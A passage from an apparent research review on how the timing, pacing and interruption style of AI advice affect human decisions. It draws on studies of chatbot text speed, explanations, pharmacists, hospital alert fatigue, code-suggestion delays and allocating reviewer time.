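p × d + (1 − p) × e

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and d and e are both 5 points. The delay that improves the impression raises decision accuracy by 3 points, even though it also raises overreliance by 5 points. The delay that gives thinking time raises decision accuracy by 5 points. A team that measured only decision accuracy would call both delays a success. But if the AI's accuracy fell to 40% on an unfamiliar type of scan, the first delay would lower decision accuracy by 1 point, while the second would still raise it by 5.

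### The same words, shown at once

A software flaw on compar:IA shows how much the way an answer appears on screen can change people's opinion of it. Visitors to the site compared two anonymous chatbot answers side by side and could vote for one. From March to May 2026, when a visitor typed a question that a chatbot had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to have the chatbot write a new answer or to reuse an old one. New answers appeared as they were written. The developers had meant the old answers to appear gradually too, but the flaw made them appear in full, typically in 0.3 seconds.

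Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received clear votes both when they appeared gradually and when they appeared instantly. The texts won 57% of those votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared instantly. Voters also judged the instant versions less complete and more often called them incorrect, although the wording was identical. Part of the difference came from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still being written, but instant answers got fewer thumbs-up than gradual ones even when both answers on the screen appeared instantly.

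Once text was appearing gradually, slowing it further had no clear benefit. Busy servers sometimes made answers take longer than usual, and Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling the time changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. Doubling the time also made visitors about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question, from a base of 23%. Nearly all of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were about a minute or longer. Some people may have stopped because they had what they needed. But doctors can discover that advice does not fit a patient by asking a follow-up question, so a system that discourages questions could do harm.

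Many of the repeated questions were as simple as asking for the capital of France, and visitors were choosing between chatbots, not making decisions about patients. But the finding matters for anyone who prepares advice before the case opens, because removing the wait may also make the advice look as though less work went into it.

### Should a designer slow a fast system down?

Park and colleagues suggest that slow advice may be worthwhile for important decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole, even though nobody would want a slow word processor. Tan and colleagues propose that makers of writing and research assistants could pace responses deliberately. Efendić, in *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences*, asks why an organisation should not set the response time to increase its staff's trust in accurate predictions. People who reject good advice make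 worse decisions, which may harm others.

The problem with this last argument is that response time also affects trust in inaccurate predictions. Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Tan and colleagues warn that novices may be the most likely to overtrust slow answers. They also cite research on deceptive design, in which staged hesitation is called "performative deliberation".

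Telling users why a delay exists is a fairly good way to distinguish the two uses. A pause that works by giving a radiologist time to look at the scan should still work when she knows its purpose, whereas one that works because she believes the software is thinking hard should become less effective once she knows the truth. Chen and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which half the readers learn that software sets the pace of the text regardless of the work behind it. Until someone runs it, a reasonable rule is to avoid any delay whose purpose the designer would have to hide. This rule would allow a delay with the message "Look at the scan first. Marks appear in 5 seconds", but not the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, which used a false processing message.

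Even when a system is honest about why it pauses, the pause takes up reviewers' time, and the evidence that pausing improves decisions comes mainly from simple visual tasks. For most systems, the better default is to show the advice as soon as the chosen order of steps allows, without misrepresenting the reason for any wait.

### When an explanation is worth checking

Explanations help only people who spend time on them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose between accepting the AI's answer, checking its explanation and solving the case themselves by weighing the effort of each against what they stand to gain. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only when checking it is easier than solving the case.

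A simplified version shows why. Let q be the chance that the AI is wrong and L the loss from following wrong advice, measured in the time that the person would give up to avoid it. Catching errors is then worth q × L per case. An explanation changes what she does only if

time to check the explanation < q × L < time to solve the case

Suppose the AI is wrong on one case in ten and a user would spend 5 minutes to avoid a mistake. Catching errors is then worth up to 30 seconds of her time per case. If solving a case herself takes 60 seconds, she will accept an AI answer that comes without an explanation. She will check an explanation if doing so takes 10 seconds, but she won't read one that takes 45 seconds to check. If she can solve the case herself in 20 seconds, she will catch the error without an explanation.

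Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exits of mazes. On hard mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers less often when it gave an explanation that was easy to check. The explanation made little difference on easy mazes, since people could find the exit themselves. Making the explanation harder to follow reduced its benefit, and offering more money for correct answers reduced overreliance.

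Mazes suit the theory unusually well because anyone can trace a path and see whether it runs into a wall. A box around a possible lung nodule is almost as easy to check, since the radiologist can look at the spot straight away. A list of the factors behind a risk score is much harder to check, because a doctor can confirm that the patient is 70 but not that the model gave age the right weight. The theory also fits the earlier result with fake hotel reviews, where people facing a penalty had more reason to check but no good way to do it.

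As an AI becomes more accurate, people have less reason to check its explanations. If it is wrong on only one case in fifty, catching errors is worth 6 seconds per case, so even an explanation that takes 10 seconds to check goes unread. Putting an explanation behind a button adds a little to the effort of checking it, so people will probably open it mainly when they already suspect a mistake. That may be fine for a long justification needed for the record. Anything meant to catch unsuspected errors should appear with the advice and take a few seconds to check.

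### Arguments that appear word by word

Language models can produce a fluent argument for almost any prediction, and the argument may be no easier to check than the case itself. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such arguments with 320 people. Some predicted whether a student had passed a course, and others predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter saw nothing else, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

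Marusich and colleagues showed participants the prediction first, then revealed the explanation word by word. They hid the answer buttons until the last word appeared, to discourage skimming and to imitate a chatbot. The text appeared at about 16 words a second on average, which is faster than most people read, so participants probably hadn't finished reading when the buttons appeared.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), but they did change reliance, meaning how often people followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong (p = 0.03). People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. The mildly persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and reliance declined with the extreme style, perhaps because people found it overdone. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in reliance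 came from cases where the AI was wrong.

Response times were longest with the extremely persuasive explanations and varied a lot from person to person. The researchers started the clock only when the full explanation had appeared, but they started it immediately for people who saw the prediction alone. The recorded times therefore exclude the seconds the text took to appear, so the explanations added more time than the results suggest.

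The design also can't separate the effect of the explanation's wording from the effect of its timing. Only people who got an explanation had to look at the AI's prediction for several seconds before they could answer, so some of their extra reliance could come from that exposure. A fairer comparison would make everyone wait equally long before answering, or show the explanation first and the prediction last.

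Making people sit through an explanation did not make them more critical of it, and gradual text may even make them less critical. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Jin and Gong in which people accepted chatbot responses more readily when the text appeared word by word rather than line by line, because they felt more immersed. The effect was weaker when they needed to understand the content. In a decision-support system, it is risky for people to accept advice more readily for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. A short explanation is better shown whole, so that the person can go straight to the part she wants to check.

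### Reasons without an answer

Another option is to show the explanation without the recommendation. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which some people saw a recommendation and its explanation before deciding, others saw both after deciding, and others saw only the explanation and had to draw the conclusion themselves. Decisions improved in all three groups, but only the people who saw the explanation alone also learned something about the subject.

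Showing the explanation without the answer gets people to think without a timer or a required first answer, because they have no conclusion to accept. This also fits the finding that a biased AI did no visible harm to decisions about a crisis hotline when it only flagged features of the case. But it is slower, since people have to work out correct answers they would otherwise have accepted within seconds. It therefore makes most sense for training, or for cases where the person's reasoning matters as much as the answer.

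Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza's *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* applies the judicial protocol from Natali's list by giving clinicians two competing diagnoses with an argument for each. Clinicians still have to judge, but they start from a short list. The study, which was still collecting data in 2025, gives each participant five cases with a single recommendation and then five with competing ones. Because everyone follows the same order, practice and fatigue could account for part of any difference between the two formats.

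### Pharmacists and a chart of probabilities

A display of the AI's uncertainty can be quicker to use than any written explanation. In early 2023, Lester and colleagues had 30 American pharmacists check whether photographs of filled pill bottles matched the prescribed drug. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with help from a neural network. The network showed half the pharmacists simple marks indicating whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. It showed the other half the same marks plus a chart of the probabilities it assigned to its predictions. The researchers chose cases on which the network was right 79% of the time, rather than its usual 98%, so that the pharmacists would see enough errors.

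| Situation | Decisions per group | Correct with marks only | Correct with marks and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rightly approves the bottle | 900 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI rightly rejects the bottle | 330 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI wrongly rejects the bottle | 240 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| AI wrongly approves the bottle | 30 | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Working alone, pharmacists accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles and rejected 81.2% of misfilled ones. When the AI advised rejection, those who saw the chart did better whether the advice was right or wrong, so the chart seems to have helped them judge that advice. When the AI advised approval, those who saw the chart were warier of both correctly filled and misfilled bottles. Lester and colleagues suggest that the chart reminded them that the AI could be wrong.

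They also conclude that the chart protects patients against wrong approvals, the most dangerous errors, but the evidence for this is very thin. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so 83.3% and 76.7% correspond to 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30, a difference of two decisions.

The chart did not appear to slow pharmacists down. Those who saw it were faster in all four situations, by between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds, on checks that took about 5 to 9 seconds. But the group without the chart was older, with an average age of 43 compared with 36, and that could explain some of the gap. Both groups were slowest when the AI wrongly rejected a good bottle, at 7.6 seconds with the chart and 9.3 without, and a careful pharmacist should take longer in that situation.

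The chart's drawback is extra double-checks. An average American community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. Suppose that 18 of them were misfilled and that the AI judged every bottle correctly. On the trial's figures, pharmacists with the chart would wrongly reject about 61 more good bottles each week than those without it, and catch roughly three more misfilled ones each month. The extra checking may be worthwhile for a drug that is dangerous when taken by mistake, but may not be for a vitamin tablet.

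## When the system should interrupt

The pharmacists in that trial expected advice on every bottle, but many decision-support systems also give unrequested advice. A prescribing system warns of an allergy while a doctor is typing an order, and a programming tool offers to finish a line of code. If the prompt comes at a bad moment, the person loses her place or dismisses it unread, and if it comes too late, she has already decided.

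### When a prompt is worth its cost

The usual way to decide when to interrupt comes from research at Microsoft in the late 1990s on "mixed-initiative" software, in which either the person or the program can start an action. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a program that scanned each email its user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. LookOut then opened the calendar, asked whether she wanted it, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected value.

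In simplified form, a system should interrupt when

chance that the person needs the prompt × benefit of acting now > cost of interruption

Suppose a doctor is writing a note when the software detects a possible drug interaction. There is a 30% chance that she needs the warning. If she does, acting on it now would be worth 20 points, but breaking her concentration would lose 5 points either way. The expected benefit is 6 points, so interrupting her has an expected net gain of 1 point. The warning would not be worth showing if the chance were below 5/20, or 25%.

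That threshold rises to 40% if the doctor is concentrating so hard that an interruption does 8 points of harm. Horvitz notes that it can also fall when someone is rushed, because going without needed help then does more harm. These effects conflict when a doctor is both rushed and concentrating hard, and a system that goes quiet whenever she is busy could withhold the warnings she most needs.

The benefit also depends on what would happen without the prompt. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a 1999 conference paper that went online in 2013, point out that people check their messages anyway. An alert is worth only the loss it prevents between now and the next time the person would have looked:

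value of an alert = loss per minute of delay × minutes until she would have looked

If an unread laboratory result does half a point of harm a minute and the doctor won't open her inbox for 20 minutes, an alert prevents 10 points of harm and justifies an interruption that does 5. If she will open it in 6 minutes, the alert prevents only 3, and the software should not interrupt her.

Combining alerts can make them worth sending when none would be on its own. If each message adds 2 points of value and each interruption subtracts 5, no message is worth sending alone. A single summary of three such messages might subtract 5.5 points, because it takes slightly longer to read, but it would add 6. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the messages' individual values can overstate the value of a batch, since messages that arrive together may repeat each other.

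### Waiting for a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a natural pause between parts of a task, when an interruption is less disruptive. A radiologist reaches one after she signs a report and before she opens the next scan. Miyata and Norman argued in 1986 that interruptions disrupt people less in some phases of a task than in others, and *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) reviews later studies that confirmed this. In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, Iqbal and Bailey (2007) found that people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications were held until a breakpoint than when they were delivered immediately. Their statistical models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse at distinguishing major ones from minor ones.

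Suppose the doctor will finish her note in four minutes, and interrupting her then would do 1 point of harm instead of 5. Whether the software should wait depends on how fast the warning's benefit falls.

| | Benefit falls by 1 a minute | Benefit falls by 4 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt now | 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 | 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 |
| Wait four minutes | 0.3 × 16 − 1 = 3.8 | 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2 |

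Waiting is better when

chance that she needs the prompt × benefit lost by waiting < cost saved by waiting

Here the breakpoint saves 4 points, so the software should wait unless the benefit falls by more than about 3.3 points a minute. Waiting for a breakpoint also makes some less certain warnings worth giving. A warning that the doctor has a 10% chance of needing loses 3 points if it interrupts her now, but gains 0.6 at the breakpoint if its benefit declines at the slower rate.

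The breakpoint may not come in four minutes. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani tested a safeguard called bounded deferral. The system holds a message while the person is busy, but delivers it after a maximum wait that she has chosen, even if she is still busy. According to *Intelligent Notification Systems*, they examined when 113 users were busy or free over two days, and suggested that such a policy can reduce interruptions while keeping people aware of important information.

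The maximum wait must be set carefully when the benefit of a warning shrinks over time. With the slower decline, interrupting the doctor stops being worthwhile after 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A system that held the warning for ten minutes and then interrupted her would deliver it late and still disrupt her work. It should keep waiting for the breakpoint, or drop the warning once it has no value left. Bounded deferral therefore suits information that somebody must eventually see, such as a dangerous test result, better than it suits a tip about the order she is writing.

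A convenient pause can also come too late in the patient's care. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 staff at a Boston hospital between September 2023 and March 2024. One clinical lead described an alert about a critical result that nobody had acknowledged five days earlier, which appears as the doctor is about to discharge the patient. The lead thought there were better moments to show the alert before then, but that it might be noisy.

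### How doctors get used to alerts

Hospitals have more experience with unrequested prompts than almost any other workplace, mostly with alerts based on if-then rules. The common problem is alert fatigue, in which people receive so many alerts that they stop paying attention.

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, followed one alert at a Singapore hospital campus from March 2017 to December 2018. It appeared when a doctor opened the record of a patient who had had a urinary catheter for a long time and was at risk of infection. The doctor could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert, in which case it reappeared the next time she opened the record.

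The alert appeared 66,049 times to 1,152 doctors, who dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under 3 seconds and about 13% in under 1 second. Doctors spent an average of 5.9 seconds on the alert the first time they saw it, but only 2.4 seconds the sixtieth time. Interns and senior specialists showed similar patterns.

To measure habit, Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a score that started at 0 and changed with every alert:

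new score = old score + r × (action − old score)

The action is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if she did anything else, and r sets how fast the habit forms. With r at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to 0.65, and acting on the next alert lowers it only to 0.59. When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, her odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on r. The analysis compared each doctor with herself at other times, so the result isn't just due to some doctors being more dismissive than others.

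This pattern still doesn't prove that habit caused the dismissals. A doctor caring for a patient who plainly needs a catheter will dismiss the alert every time she opens the record, and her score will rise even though she is thinking clearly. A short dwell time doesn't show carelessness either when a doctor has already seen the same text dozens of times. The hospital's design also encouraged the pattern, because dismissing the alert took one click, while stopping it for good meant giving a reason or changing the patient's treatment. Each patient set off more than 30 alerts on average.

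Many dismissals are correct. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts about adverse drug events in 2014, about 5.5 million of them (roughly one in ten) inappropriately. Those inappropriate dismissals led to an estimated 196,600 adverse drug events. A hospital therefore has to consider dismissals without judging an alert by its dismissal rate alone.

The interruption rule doesn't account for whether the person reads the prompt. If she reads only one alert in four, the expected benefit of the drug warning falls from 6 points to 1.5, below the 5 points needed to justify the interruption. Every needless alert may lower that share further, making later alerts less useful. Those later alerts may come from other departments, none of which has much reason to limit its own alerts.

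Removing alerts can increase the number of useful ones that people read, even if it removes some useful ones. Suppose a ward gets 100 alerts a day, doctors need 10 of them, and they read a quarter of all alerts. They will read 2.5 useful alerts a day on average. If the hospital cuts the total to 30 and loses one useful alert, doctors will still read more useful alerts than before as long as they read more than 28% of what is left.

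The time alerts take is easier to measure, but it is probably the smaller problem. Khan and Schnipper cite a large health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or just under 5 seconds per alert. That is not much for a whole health system, though it adds to utilisation where staff are already stretched. The figure does not seem to include the time people need to resume what they were doing. They also cite work in which up to 96% of alerts were ignored.

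Hospitals find it hard to remove alerts because the people who approve them worry about different mistakes than clinicians do. A member of one of the Boston hospital's approval groups said opinion leaned towards "over alerting is better than under alerting". An information systems specialist considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time. Clinicians wanted the most disruptive alerts kept for the most serious risks, and said they would tolerate false alarms for those. Yet their common example of an unhelpful alert was the one for sepsis, which is among the most serious risks in a hospital. They seem to lose that tolerance when an alert is rarely right or rarely gives them new information. These views come from the few people who agreed to an interview, and about 431 of those contacted never replied.

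### Pop-ups, sidebars and hard stops

An alert that appears in a sidebar interrupts less than one that covers the screen, but people may not see it. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, had 12 hospital clinicians try two versions of a rule-based reminder to prescribe a heart drug. One popped up when they started to order laboratory tests, and the other was a link in a checklist at the side of the patient's record.

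Clinicians noticed the pop-up readily, but many found it got in the way. Seven of the 12 did not quickly notice the link, and the researchers had to point it out. Four of those seven had already used the pop-up version, so knowing about the reminder did not help them find it. Preferences varied partly with people's jobs. A resident who went through every patient's checklist at the end of the day liked the link, while a first-year resident who was busy entering orders thought the pop-up would stop her from missing the drug. A laboratory study of 12 people can identify such problems but can't show how common they are.

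The interruption rule can help choose between a pop-up and a sidebar link. Suppose the pop-up has a benefit of 20 points if the person needs it, and its disruption counts as 5 points. The link's disruption counts as only 1 point, but its expected benefit is half as large because people often miss it. The link is worth showing when the chance that the person needs it is above 10%, and the pop-up becomes the better choice only above 40%. Between 25% and 40%, the pop-up's expected benefit outweighs its disruption, but the link is still the better choice.

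Some of the clinicians suggested combining the versions, with a link that turns into a pop-up if nobody has dealt with it by the end of the day. This is bounded deferral, and it lets clinicians choose their own breakpoint while the delay is harmless.

Postponing an alert with a "remind me later" button can take as much time as dealing with it. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023) studied two alerts about smoking that seven American cancer clinics introduced in 2019 and 2020. A postponed alert returned after 10 minutes or when someone reopened the record. On average, the first alert appeared 2.7 times for each time staff completed it, and the second appeared 2.1 times. Staff spent 52 seconds per visit postponing the first alert and 53 completing it. For the second, they spent 67 seconds postponing and 50 completing. Some of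 the postponing time probably came from visits where staff put the alert off more than once, but that is a normal result of bringing it back every 10 minutes.

The smoking alerts also show that people can respond to an alert without doing the task it prompts. Providers responded to the second alert without postponing it in 87% of visits, but referred the patient to a smoking cessation clinic in only 2%. Most patients were not ready to quit, so the low referral rate is not necessarily the providers' fault. For the first alert, staff marked the smoking questions as completed in 55% of visits, but the record contained the answers in only 32%.

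A hard stop, at the other extreme, prevents the person from going ahead. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a "nearly hard stop", which clinicians could bypass only in limited ways. It appeared when a clinician ordered both the blood thinner warfarin and an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen warfarin's effect. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the group with the hospitals' usual procedure. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

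The alert worked as its designers intended, which caused the problem for those four patients. A mistaken hard stop may leave a patient without treatment, whereas a mistaken ordinary alert takes only a few seconds of the doctor's time. Suppose a hard stop is right 95% of the time, with a benefit of 20 points, but in the other 5% it delays an urgent drug and does 500 points of harm. Its average benefit is 19 points and its average harm is 25, so the hospital would be better off without it. Hard stops make most sense for orders that are almost never right, such as ten times the normal dose, and even then an emergency doctor needs a quick way to override them.

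### A controller for code suggestions

AI coding assistants must decide whether to interrupt far more often than hospital alert systems do, because they could suggest code at every pause in typing. The controller in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) adjusts how long the assistant waits before showing a suggestion. It updates this delay once a minute from three inputs: how many suggestions the programmer accepted and rejected in the last minute, whether she is writing code or debugging it, and the previous delay. A language model judges whether she is writing or debugging from her recent activity and edits. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels on more than 84% of a small test set.

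The bounds on the delay depend on what she is doing. When she is writing code, the delay ranges from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds, with a base of 1.1. When she is debugging, it ranges from 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, with a base of 1.3. The researchers chose base delays longer than about 97% of the typical gaps between keystrokes, so that most suggestions would appear only after she had paused.

Within those bounds, the delay gets shorter as she accepts more suggestions. If A is the share she accepted, the controller first calculates

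L(x) = 2 / (1 + e^(−x)) − 1

raw score = L(10 × (A − 0.15))

This S-shaped curve is steepest at an acceptance rate of 15%, around which the researchers thought programmers begin to find suggestions distracting. The controller then stretches the raw score so that it runs from exactly −1 when she accepts nothing to exactly 1 when she accepts everything:

S = 2 × (raw score − L(−1.5)) / (L(8.5) − L(−1.5)) − 1

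delay = base × (1 − K × S)

where K is the difference between the longest and shortest delays divided by their sum, or 0.273 when she is writing code.

A programmer who is writing code and accepts 15% of suggestions has a raw score of 0. L(−1.5) is −0.635 and L(8.5) is almost 1, so S is about −0.223. Her delay is 1.1 × (1 + 0.273 × 0.223), or about 1.17 seconds. The delay would be 1.34 seconds at 5% acceptance and 0.86 seconds at 40%.

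The delay can change by at most 0.1 seconds per update. If a programmer's delay is 1.4 seconds and the target is 1.17, it goes to 1.3, then 1.2, and reaches 1.17 in the third minute. Without this limit, some suggestions arrived just as programmers started typing again. A minute with no accepted or rejected suggestions counts as 0% acceptance, so the delay also rises while the programmer is reading or away from their desk.

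The researchers tested the controller over two months, in three successive phases of at least two weeks each. The fixed delays in the second phase ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the day. A "blind" rejection is one that came within 0.3 seconds, too soon for the programmer to have read the suggestion.

| Phase | Suggestions | Accepted | Blind share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.7% |
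| Fixed delays | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| Adaptive delays | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.36% |

Most of the rise in acceptance, 10.5 of 13.7 percentage points, came from adding a fixed delay. The further gain from the adaptive controller was barely significant (p = 0.045), and even that overstates the evidence, because the test treats each suggestion as independent when all of them went to the same few people. Only nine of the 25 programmers invited used the tool enough to be included in the analysis. Since everyone went through the phases in the same order, some of the gain could also come from practice with the tool or from changes in their work. A team building a similar tool should probably start with a fixed pause of about a second and add a controller only if a randomised test shows that it helps.

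The number of accepted suggestions did not rise with the acceptance rate. Programmers accepted 267 in the first phase, 189 in the second and 192 in the third. The phases were not equally long or busy, so these totals can't show whether programmers got more or less help, but they do show that a higher acceptance rate can come entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. That is still worthwhile because it reduces interruptions and computing costs.

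### Why acceptance is the wrong target for advice

Al Awad and colleagues acknowledge that an accepted suggestion is not necessarily useful. A programmer may accept routine code and rewrite it later, or reject correct code because she dislikes its style. The researchers propose measuring how much people edit accepted code, whether it compiles and how long the task takes.

The problem is worse in a decision-support system, because accepting wrong advice also counts as a success. In the earlier invented example of 100 scans, the two designs were equally accurate, but radiologists accepted 94 recommendations under design A and 78 under design B. A team that judged the designs by acceptance would choose A, where overreliance was twice as high.

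A controller that learns from acceptance would make the mistake worse over time. Someone who approves everything would get the shortest delay allowed, and so the least time to look at the case before the next recommendation appeared. A careful reviewer who often disagreed with the AI would wait longer for each recommendation, even though she uses them well. Acceptance is a reasonable signal of how annoying a prompt is, but learning when a prompt improves a decision requires data on whether the decision was right, which may take months to arrive in medicine or lending.

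### Who should control the timing

Newer AI assistants can offer help with a whole task, not just the next line, and several studies from 2026 examine who should decide when they offer it. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, 2026) gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles. A third could press a button for help. Another third set a timer before each puzzle for how long they had to be idle before help arrived. The rest had no help. The AI was a search algorithm that always made the best moves, and both time and help cost money.

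The three groups got about equally far with the puzzles. People rated the AI as more helpful with the timer (5.0 out of 7) than with the button (4.1), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.097). It became significant only when the researchers adjusted for how often people had used help or how far they had got (p = 0.028 and 0.039). The timer could have affected both, so the adjusted results are weak evidence that people prefer it. Letting the software start the help seems to have done no obvious harm when people had set the conditions themselves.

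People who got no help in the experiment disagreed about when they would have wanted it. Ten of the 12 who planned their moves systematically preferred to ask for help, while five of the nine who worked by trial and error wanted it to arrive after failed attempts. A single setting is unlikely to suit both groups.

An idle period can also be a poor guide to whether someone is stuck. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 employees of a large software company spent a week using a text editor with AI "partners" that they designed themselves. Writers chose which events could prompt each partner, such as a five-second pause, the end of a sentence or a selection of text. They also described when its help would be relevant, for instance when a claim lacked evidence. A language model checked whether that description applied before a suggestion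 appeared.

The writers ignored 58% of the 1,100 suggestions, including 64% of those that followed a pause but only 35% of those that followed a text selection. A pause in typing is not always a breakpoint, because the writer may be stuck or may be in the middle of a thought. A system that waits for a pause may therefore interrupt when the writer is concentrating hardest. Selecting text is a clearer sign that the writer wants to do something with it.

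Yet the writers rated the timing at 7.9 out of 10. Each suggestion began as a small tag beside the text, which faded after 15 seconds if the writer kept typing, so ignoring it took no effort. Under the interruption rule, a prompt that disrupts people so little can be worthwhile even if they usually ignore it. The Singapore doctors, by contrast, had to click to dismiss every catheter alert, and it came back. But the writing study had no comparison group, and a fading tag would be a bad way to deliver a warning that somebody has to see.

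Leaving people to ask for help also has a weakness, because many don't ask. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in *Sensing What Surveys Miss* in which often fewer than 10% of survey respondents used optional explanations. They built a system that measured 32 people's skin conductance and mouse movements during factual questions and offered a language model's explanation when they seemed to be struggling. With well-timed help, people answered 62% of questions correctly, compared with 41% in the comparison conditions. The share of occasions when someone needed help and got none fell from 50.9% to 22.9%.

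In those comparison conditions, help came at random or at deliberately wrong moments. The results show that timing matters, but they don't establish that sensors work better than a help button or a simple timer. Employees may object to an employer recording signs of stress from their skin, so designers would need to show that sensors have a clear advantage over simpler methods before asking employees to accept them.

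For advice that people can safely miss, it makes sense to let them set the conditions for an interruption and have the software apply them. One clinician in Khan and Schnipper's interviews asked for something similar, wanting only the alerts he or she had found useful. But, like advice on request, user-set conditions won't catch oversights, and the alerts a clinician finds least useful may include one she will need. Warnings about serious harm should therefore stay outside her control. The hospital can choose their timing but should have to justify each one, or they will multiply until she dismisses them unread too.

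## Choosing the pace case by case

Most of the designs described so far use the same order of steps, wait and deadline for every case. But 15 extra seconds can prevent a mistake on a doubtful case without helping on an obvious one. In the queueing example, pausing on one case in five lengthened the wait far less than pausing on every case. If the software can identify which cases or people need more time, a team could make more accurate decisions in the same working day.

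### Time as a budget

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, which appeared in its published form in 2022, treat reviewers' time as a fixed total and work out how to divide it. Their model covers advice-first decisions with two possible answers:

team accuracy = P(agree | AI right) × p + P(disagree | AI wrong) × (1 − p)

This is the accuracy formula from the 100-scan example, with p again the chance that the AI is right. P(agree | AI right) is how often people follow correct advice, and P(disagree | AI wrong) is how often they reject wrong advice, which with only two answers means giving the right one. (A later equation in the paper appears to leave out a "1 −", which would count agreement with wrong advice as a success.)

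The model describes anchoring as giving the AI's advice too much weight:

odds of an answer = (evidence in the case)^α × (evidence from the AI's advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Someone who weighs everything correctly has α, β and γ equal to 1, while someone who anchors on the AI has a β above 1. Suppose the prior odds are even, a student's record favours "fail" by 3 to 1, and the AI predicts "pass" with advice worth odds of 2 to 1. An unbiased person ends up at 3 to 2 for "fail" and rejects the advice. Someone whose β is 2 treats the advice as worth 4 to 1, ends up at 4 to 3 for "pass", and follows it.

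Rastogi and colleagues expect people to move away from the AI's answer when they have more time. Their allocation rule therefore gives every high-confidence case the minimum time and divides the remaining time among the low-confidence cases. If the average is 17.5 seconds per case, the minimum is 10 and the AI has low confidence in about half the cases, each low-confidence case gets 25 seconds.

The rule is optimal if more time never lowers the team's accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. The second assumption is stronger. It makes sense if the AI is better than the person on high-confidence cases, since thinking longer would then mostly give her a chance to abandon the right answer. Taken literally, it would mean giving her no time on those cases, but Rastogi and colleagues keep the minimum time above zero because the AI's confidence may be wrong.

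### From 10 seconds to 25

To check that more time reduces anchoring, the researchers asked 47 online workers to predict whether students had passed a course. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, along with a prediction from a simple statistical model. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 students in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and they could not move on early.

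In eight of the 36 student cases, the researchers planted an error by reversing a correct AI prediction of medium difficulty. People rejected 48% of the planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The estimated increase was about 1 percentage point per second, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 1.8. In the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had.

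These figures probably overstate the benefit of extra time, because people had a fair chance of spotting the planted errors, and natural errors may be harder to see. The experiment also doesn't separately show how often people followed correct advice, so using the formula requires a guess. Suppose agreement with correct advice falls from 90% at 10 seconds to 88% at 25.

| AI right | Accuracy at 10 seconds | Accuracy at 25 seconds | Change in points | 15 seconds pay if an error costs more than |
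|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73.2% | 79.6% | +6.4 | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 81.6% | 83.8% | +2.2 | 11 minutes |
| 90% | 85.8% | 85.9% | +0.1 | 4 hours |
| 98% | 89.2% | 87.6% | −1.6 | No price |

By the same break-even rule as for judgment-first, extra time improves accuracy only when

p < 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.02), or about 0.90

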